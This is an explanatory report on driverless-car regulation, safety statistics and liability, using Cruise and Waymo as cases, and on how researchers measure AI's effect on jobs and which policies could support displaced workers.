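
An outside law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next morning. Staff at those meetings tried to play the full video, but connection problems interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

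Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. These amounts were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business. The crash reporting duty was federal, but California had the power to take the cars off the road, and losing its permits there did Cruise far more damage than the payments. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

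In 2025 NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline, so a company would now have five days to first report a crash like this one. Some commenters asked for independent verification of reports, but NHTSA said in May 2026 that this was unnecessary for now and would delay important information. It said it also uses police reports, news coverage and complaints, and investigates further where needed. The concern about delay is reasonable, but Cruise omitted what happened in the few seconds after the first impact, which a police officer or journalist arriving later would not have seen.

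### Approval before sale in Europe and Britain

Under type approval, a European carmaker submits its design to an authority in one EU country instead of certifying it itself. The authority arranges tests and checks the maker's evidence. Once it approves the design, the maker can sell it across the EU. In 2022, the EU adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, initially limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The maker must show how it manages safety throughout development, pass tests in selected traffic situations and report on performance after launch. Individual countries still decide where such cars may operate.

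European officials therefore see evidence about the driving system before the public rides in it, at the usual cost of a slower start.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it. The government's safety principles must aim for such cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. An approved company takes legal responsibility for how the car drives. Leaving out or falsifying safety information can be a crime, including for senior managers. Such a rule would have given Cruise's executives a stronger reason to disclose that their car had dragged a pedestrian. The full scheme is not due to begin until the second half of 2027, although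 the government planned to allow commercial pilots from 2026.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a global framework for driverless cars. It consists of one regulation for countries that use type approval and a parallel one that countries with self-certification can also use. The United States, China, Japan and European countries voted in favour, according to NHTSA. The draft of the parallel regulation called for a safety management system, monitoring after launch and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its intended use.

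The US vote doesn't bind Tesla or Zoox, because NHTSA would first have to turn the regulation into a federal standard. That could be difficult because US law requires such standards to be objective, so that a maker can run the test and know whether its car passes, but two competent engineers can read the same safety case and disagree. A fixed set of driving tests avoids this problem, but a company can train its software for those tests and still miss dangers they don't cover.

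### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

The obvious alternative is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock estimated that this would take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

The human benchmark they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. If a fleet has a death rate of p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without any deaths is about e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, its record must be long enough that a fleet with the human death rate would match it only 5% of the time:

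e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This assumes nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes more than ten billion miles.

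Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock used, the same formula requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a fleet could avoid minor collisions and still have occasional fatal crashes at high speed.

The software also keeps changing, so miles driven last year are less informative about a version the company installed last week. On the other hand, the calculation ignores everything engineers know about the car before it starts driving. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, argued that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. That can reduce the miles needed, but only if the earlier confidence was justified, and people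 may disagree about that more than about the miles.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has driven far enough for useful comparisons. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, covered its driving without a human behind the wheel through January 2025. The study appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Relative to the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had:

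- 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death
- 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians
- 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists
- 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that injured someone, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%

These differences are large, and chance is unlikely to explain them. The human benchmark deserves more scrutiny, because it depends partly on an estimate. The researchers took police-reported crashes from the areas where Waymo operates, limited them to similar vehicles and roads, and adjusted for where in those areas Waymo's cars drive. They also had to estimate how many human crashes with injuries the police never hear about. A higher estimate makes Waymo look better by comparison, but the intersection result is too strong for a modest error to explain.

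Kusano and several of his co-authors work for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage and reported the crashes. Insurance claims provide a partial check, because people outside the company file them. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo staff also worked on that study, so it isn't fully independent.

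Some people also object to using the average human driver as a benchmark. If a robotaxi replaces a sober professional taxi driver, it should be compared with that driver, and Waymo's advantage is probably smaller. But the average is the right benchmark if robotaxis replace the whole mix of people who now drive, including drunk drivers. Crash data can't show which drivers robotaxis will replace.

56.7 million miles is too few to compare death rates. At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a more than 50% chance of having none. Waymo reported 127 million miles by September 2025 and, given its growth rate, has very probably passed 275 million since. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, so it no longer applies. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped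 vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so it includes this one.

The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where speeds are higher and where Waymo has since had to suspend service. It covers only Waymo, which uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Tesla relies on cameras, so a good record for one company is weak evidence about the other.

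### New federal rules in 2026

NHTSA is removing old requirements faster than it is writing new ones. In 2022 it adapted 13 crash protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In March and April 2026 it proposed exceptions covering gear displays, windscreen equipment and the location of the tyre information label. Its most important proposal, in June, would drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive, but keep the braking performance requirements. NHTSA argues that a pedal could be a hazard because a passenger might press it by accident.

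NHTSA also intends to revise standards for mirrors, lights and dashboard controls. Once it finishes, companies like Zoox may no longer need individual exemptions, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Morrison said at a recent workshop that final rules should come soon, 凤凰网 reported on 3 December.

A rule on driving behaviour is further away. NHTSA began work on it in March 2026 and is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop tests. The Office of Management and Budget's summary of the plan describes "behavioral competencies" that NHTSA would assess with objective, repeatable tests. NHTSA has started trials at intersections with several companies, and Morrison wants to finish the first requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

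If both projects keep to their schedules, companies will be able to sell cars without pedals for a couple of years before any federal standard covers how the cars drive. Cathy Chase, president of a highway safety group, told Axios that officials were favouring mass deployment with "no evidence yet that they're safe". Her criticism is too strong for Waymo, but reasonable for a company with little public data. The case for going ahead is that NHTSA can still order recalls and a driving test written too early could measure the wrong skills for years.

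An average crash rate is not enough to judge whether robotaxis are safe, because they can also obstruct emergency crews. In San Francisco, they have driven through crime scenes and blocked firefighters and paramedics, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that many Waymo cars sat idle in heavy traffic on 4 July 2026 and that there had been malfunctions during power cuts. In July 2026, the Department of Transportation called a car that can't deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

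The Standing General Order doesn't require a report when a robotaxi delays an ambulance without touching anything, because that isn't a crash. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to publish data on sudden stops and blocked emergency crews. His later AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require standard procedures for emergencies and a 24-hour hotline, and would let officials digitally close an area to driverless cars. San Francisco's mayor and Waymo both support it. The city's fire chief said many of these measures already exist there, which helps explain their agreement.

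A broader bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require companies to prepare safety cases, raise the cap on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year per maker, and limit the states' power to regulate driving systems. Federal standards already override state standards on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. There is no federal standard for driving, so a broader override could remove state checks before anything replaces them, which is a serious drawback after the Cruise case.

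### Who pays after a crash

In the United States, state law mostly decides who is responsible for a crash, using old rules on carelessness and defective products. At level 2 the human driver is usually responsible, but the maker can share the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for his phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

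At level 4 no one in the car is driving, so an injured person would normally sue the company running the robotaxi service. If that company also built the driving system, as Waymo and Zoox did, it can't easily shift the blame. Liability would be harder to establish for a privately owned level 4 car, because the owner, the carmaker, the software supplier and the repair shop could all blame each other. In either case, much of the evidence is in the company's logs, and the victim may need expensive experts to show what the software did wrong.

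Meeting the federal standards doesn't generally protect a carmaker from these lawsuits, unlike full FDA approval for a medical device. The exception is when a lawsuit would conflict with a choice federal regulators made. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Companies can't do much with that argument while no federal standard covers driving, but they will have a reason to try it once NHTSA adopts one.

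Criminal law fits driverless cars less well. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company and instead charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A robotaxi has no backup driver to charge. For traffic violations, California has authorized police to send a notice to the company from July 2026.

Under a 2018 law in Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the maker, so the injured person doesn't have to begin by proving who was at fault. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drove itself, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance and for driving properly after taking back control.

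## How automation's effect on jobs is measured

A robotaxi with a perfect safety record can still put a taxi driver out of work. Job losses from automation are harder to investigate than crashes because many are never recorded. A company that replaces people with software sometimes announces layoffs, but it may instead choose not to advertise the next vacancy, and nobody can identify the person who would have been hired.

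### The task model

Much of the economics of automation starts from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks that employers assign to either people or machines. New technology then has three effects on the demand for workers:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks that people used to do, so employers need fewer people for them.
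- Productivity: production gets cheaper, customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- Reinstatement: the technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the internet as an example of a technology that created jobs this way.

In the model, automation always reduces labour's share of income, which is the part of the economy's output paid to workers, and new tasks always raise it. Wages don't necessarily fall when labour's share does, because a smaller share of a bigger economy can still be more money.

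Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and workers receive 60 of them. Employers then automate some tasks, and labour's share falls from 60% to 54%:

total wages = labour's share × output

60 = 0.54 × output

output = 60 / 0.54 ≈ 111.1

Output must therefore rise by more than 11.1% for total wages to grow. If it rises by only 5%, total wages fall to 56.7 units, even though the economy is richer. If new tasks bring labour's share back up to 57%, output has to rise by only about 5.3% to keep total wages the same.

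Mediocre automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, can be worse for workers than brilliant technology. A phone menu that is barely cheaper than a receptionist displaces the receptionist but adds almost nothing to output, so it creates little new demand for other workers.

The arithmetic covers only total wages, which can grow even if an occupation disappears or all the gains go to people who were already well paid.

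Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate the size of these effects in the United States. They attributed three decades of slower employment growth to slower productivity growth, slower creation of new tasks and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. That calculation needs decades of data, so it can't show early on which effect will be largest for AI. Researchers who want an earlier answer have instead tried to work out which jobs AI could do.

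### Scoring jobs by their tasks

The best-known early attempt was *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on descriptions of each. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine characteristics of the work, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires. They used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable.

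Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. They thought machines might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two, but they explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. Many people nevertheless remembered the 47% figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear.

A weakness of this method is that it labels whole occupations, even though people with the same job title can do very different tasks and most jobs include something that is hard to automate. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did and estimated that only 9% of jobs across 21 wealthy countries were highly automatable.

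Researchers now usually rate tasks and add them up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, did this for large language models. For each task in a US government database of occupations, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, without lowering quality. There were three possible ratings:

- E0: no such saving.
- E1: the language model alone is enough.
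- E2: the saving is possible only with extra software built around the model.

An occupation's exposure score usually counts each E1 task fully and each E2 task as half. If a job has 20 equally important tasks, of which four are E1, ten are E2 and six are E0, its exposure is (4 + 5) / 20, or 45%. The score would be 20% if only E1 tasks counted, and 70% if E2 tasks counted fully.

These scores partly agree with older ones. Earlier measures, including Frey and Osborne's, explain 60% to 72% of the variation in the new scores when combined with wages. Jobs more exposed to robots tend to score lower, since language models are most useful in office work and least useful in fields such as farming and mining.

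*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* applied the scores to 7,894 publicly traded US companies. It calculated each company's average score, weighting each occupation by its number of employees. The average company had 17% of its tasks exposed to language models alone, 47% on the usual half-weighted score, and 77% if companies fully integrated the models into their software. The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, so a quoted figure is unclear unless the measure is named.

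### Why exposure is not job loss

If software halves the time an accounting firm's ten bookkeepers need for 40% of their work, each client takes 20% less time, and eight bookkeepers can do what ten did before. The firm could dismiss two people. But if it cuts its prices and attracts 25% more clients, it needs all ten. The exposure score is 40% in both cases.

Automation's effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, whether anyone adopts the software, and whether the remaining tasks need a person. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes a similar argument about 921 US occupations. It notes that people may keep jobs AI could technically do because customers want human contact or institutions need someone to be accountable. OpenAI has an interest in playing down job losses, but the argument is standard economics and doesn't depend on trusting the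 company.

Exposure scores also go out of date. The widely used ratings describe what people in 2023 thought language models could do, and the models of late 2026 can work alone for much longer. The percentages are now much less reliable than the ranking of occupations, which may still be about right because office work remains easier for a language model than roofing.

Exposure is therefore more useful for choosing which workers to compare than for predicting what will happen to them. Most of the recent employment studies use it that way.

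### The payroll study of young workers

The most prominent of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure and compares workers of the same age across the groups.

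From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of mass job loss. Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. Base pay hardly changed.

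The strongest hint that AI is responsible comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but showed no similar pattern in occupations where users mostly get help with their own work. It's hard to see why high interest rates would produce that difference. But the data come from one company's product, and people who ask Claude bookkeeping questions aren't necessarily bookkeepers.

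Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. They tested other explanations by comparing only occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

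| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | No |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | No |
| How common remote work is | −15.2 | No |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | Borderline |
| All three | −8.0 | Yes |

Controlling for education changes the estimates by far the most, and the change is difficult to interpret. Something else, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates and been mistaken for an effect of AI. But language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range, which seems right.

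ADP's clients also aren't typical of the whole economy. They are larger than average, and the sample has relatively few shops and restaurants. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly for education, health and public administration, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

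### Remote work, interest rates and other suspects

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame working from home. Remote staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from colleagues, which makes a beginner a worse investment. The jobs that people can do at home are largely the jobs that language models can help with, so a study that measures only remote work or only exposure to language models could easily include the other's effect in its estimate.

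Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart on either measure. When they analysed both together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

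Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this in the payroll data and couldn't. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work, and the gap for young workers also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. The results most likely differ because of the data. Payroll records show whom a company paid, while online résumés depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. But Lambert and Schindler cover four countries and far more employers.

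If remote work is the main problem, companies could fix much of it by training and supervising beginners better, but if AI is the main problem, governments may need much larger remedies.

Other critics focus on timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records from every US state. It found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The rise closely followed interest rates. After accounting for rates, the paper found that exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

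This is good evidence against the idea that AI caused a wave of layoffs through 2025. It is weaker evidence about young people who never got hired, because they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this decline also began before ChatGPT.

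The payroll data show some of the same history, with exposed occupations doing unusually well early in the pandemic and then losing ground. By November 2022 they were back to about their usual position relative to other jobs. A simple return to normal would have ended there, but they kept falling for more than three years, including after interest rates came down. The interest rate test in the table is weaker than it looks, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries.

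Government payroll records can be used to check the size of the effect. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) compared industries within states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker estimated that interest rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

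Hiring in Tucker's data dropped almost immediately after ChatGPT came out, a little too soon for companies' use of it to explain the drop. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Employers might have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

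### Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't

These studies all infer AI's effect from the type of job, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they used it. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and journalists. In the 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after the technology arrived.

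Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't cut it any more than other workplaces.

This is probably the best evidence that something other than AI explains at least part of the decline. If chatbots were replacing beginners, we would expect the companies using them to have hired fewer beginners.

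There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on comparing companies that have adopted AI with those that haven't. A company that hasn't adopted AI may still stop hiring because it expects to adopt it, or because a competitor that uses AI is taking its customers, and the comparison would miss both effects. The records also end in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots to draft text and answer questions. AI agents that can finish a day's programming work came later, and the payroll gap has widened since then.

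SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. These figures look reassuring but are also inconclusive. They come from a household survey that, according to Brookings, is too small for detailed comparisons of narrow age groups. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll study, so even a large fall in their hiring would barely change the average for all ages.

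The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tested several explanations together, including weak demand for labour, fewer manufacturing jobs and growing demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, it attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to the demand for AI skills. This means employers want beginners who already know how to use AI, which is a different mechanism from AI doing the work.

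Together, the studies show fairly clearly that young people in the US are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the cause. The main evidence is that the gap has kept growing and is concentrated where people use AI to do whole tasks. But nobody has convincingly separated AI's effect from those of remote work, interest rates and changes in education.

### The labour market in late 2026

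The overall US job market is weak but far from collapse. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). HRD America reported in December that unemployment was 4.0% in November and that the number of jobs fell slightly that month.

Announced layoffs look more dramatic. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than 16 times the October number, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same count. This increase suggests that a few large companies can greatly change the monthly total.

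From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, which was 21% of all the cuts they announced and up 160% from the same period of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, Inland News Today reported. In November, insurers and consumer product makers cited AI, as did technology firms.

These counts rely on companies' own explanations for their job cuts. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient with AI, a practice critics call "AI washing". Some of the cuts are also a long way off. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its supply chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertise, which is where the payroll study found most of the change. US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5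 million people every month, so the cuts attributed to AI over eleven months equal less than a tenth of one ordinary month's total.

Labour's share of US income has reached a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. In the task model, labour's share falls when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. But the share can also fall because companies gain the power to charge higher prices, so the decline doesn't show that AI is the cause. Total pay can still rise while the share falls. If the share drops from 50% to 49.6%, total pay stays the same if output grows by 0.8%, and rises if output grows faster.

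### What happened to taxi and truck drivers

Driving was one of the first occupations that people expected AI to eliminate. Frey and Osborne estimated an 89% probability that taxi driving could be automated and a 79% probability for heavy truck driving. In December 2016, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 million to 3.1 million US jobs.

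The number of heavy truck drivers then rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to about 2 million in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projected further growth through 2034. Driverless trucks took much longer to arrive than people expected. Aurora, which develops them, started carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

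The early estimates also misjudged what truck drivers do. In 2019, Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed out that drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, handle paperwork and deal with customers. Long motorway journeys are the easiest part of the job to automate, but only a minority of drivers spend most of their time on them. Gittleman and Monaco estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 jobs were at risk.

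Uber and Lyft disrupted the taxi business by using software to bring in more human drivers. In a 2018 study of US cities, Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Frey found that Uber's arrival cut existing taxi drivers' earnings by about 10%, with little sign that it reduced their employment. Ride-hailing made it much easier to become a driver and made rides cheaper, so more people took them.

Robotaxis are starting to compete with those drivers in cities where they have permits. Waymo provides about 357,000 rides a week in California. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, that many rides would take about 4,500 drivers. The number of jobs lost is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have driven, walked or stayed at home. California has more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers, many of them part-time, so Waymo's effect on the state's total is still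 small. It could be much larger in San Francisco, where many of the rides take place. If Waymo keeps tripling its rides each year, the effect will be obvious fairly soon.

Current statistics are badly suited to detecting driving jobs lost to automation. Driving scores low on exposure to language models, so studies that compare workers by exposure, such as the payroll study, tend to put drivers in the less exposed group. If robotaxis and driverless trucks eliminated driving jobs, employment in that group would fall, and AI's effect on office workers would look smaller than it was. Most ride-hailing drivers are also self-employed, which keeps them off company payrolls and usually out of unemployment insurance, and a driver who loses a third of her fares to Waymo still counts as employed.

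## Policies for workers who lose jobs to automation

Governments have to choose remedies for job loss before anyone knows how much AI will cause. Many of the options are old programmes designed for factory closures, and they depend on jobs being available elsewhere in the economy. A few would make sense only if machines did nearly all the work. According to Brookings, neither kind got much federal attention in the United States until 2026, partly because the economy was strong and unemployment was low.

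The table lists the main remedies, roughly in order of how much job loss each could cope with.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who receives | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices and better data | Employers, and taxpayers who fund the statistics | Workers get a warning and officials get information | A mass layoff |
| Retraining | Mostly taxpayers | Displaced workers who enrol | A layoff, sometimes with proof of its cause |
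| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | Displaced workers who take a worse-paid job | A new job at lower pay |
| Tax on automation | Companies that sell or use AI, and partly their customers | Whoever the revenue supports | Sale or use of the technology |
| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | The unemployed, the poor or everyone | Job loss, low income or nothing at all |
| Shared ownership | Shareholders of AI companies, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | The public | Dividends or very high profits |

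### Layoff notices and better data

US law makes most employers with at least 100 workers give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. This gives people time to look for another job but doesn't replace income. The law doesn't require employers to say whether a machine took over the work. New York added a question about this to its state form in March 2025, and for most of the first year no employer answered yes.

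Some members of Congress want more disclosure of AI's effects on jobs. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly addressed these effects. They mostly support data collection and training. One of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would also change how employers handle layoffs, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

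GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A manager who cuts ten jobs after a bad quarter and buys AI software in the same month may not know how many of the cuts the software caused. Layoff notices also don't count jobs that companies never advertise. Better statistics are still worth paying for, because several larger remedies would start automatically when unemployment reaches a set level.

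### Retraining

The US tested retraining on a large scale through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme created in 1962 for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Workers petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether trade had caused their layoffs. If it had, the government paid for their training and gave them cash while they studied. Before 2009, full-time trainees could receive up to two years of payments, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. In July 2022, Congress let the programme's power to approve new groups of workers lapse.

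The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to end Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). It cited a 2012 evaluation by Mathematica Policy Research, which found that participants earned less four years later than similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Three earlier evaluations had also found TAA ineffective. But these studies needed a fair comparison group, which is hard to find because people who lose jobs to imports often come from shrinking industries and may do worse than other unemployed people whether or not they get training.

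Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a better comparison in 20 years of records. Some TAA investigators approved many more petitions than others, and cases reached them almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. By the end of the ten years, they no longer earned more per year.

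Hyman's result deserves more weight than the earlier ones because his method doesn't rely on guessing which workers are similar. But it measures the effect of the whole package, including the cash payments, so training may account for only part of the benefit. The fading advantage is also a concern for workers displaced by AI, because someone who retrains for another office job may find that the same software can now do that job too.

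The results of retraining also depend on its design. *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), a set of US policy proposals from the AI company Anthropic, notes that evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, while short courses connected to specific employers have raised incomes significantly. These courses are hard to expand quickly because they train people for jobs that companies are already trying to fill.

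Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes an initial budget of about $700 million a year, which could rise or fall with the number of displaced workers. In 2026, US employers attributed job cuts to AI at an annual rate of about 155,000. The initial budget would provide about $4,500 for each of those workers, enough for a short course. If AI displaced three million people a year, it would provide about $230 each.

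More money for retraining wouldn't create vacancies. If 100,000 bookkeepers train as care workers and employers need only 20,000, most of the trainees will still be unemployed or will take jobs that other people would have had.

### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers find another job but earn less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference. According to NBER, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began offering it in 2002 to workers aged 50 and over, paying up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. The total was usually limited to $10,000. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $42,000 job could receive $4,000 a year, or $8,000 over two years.

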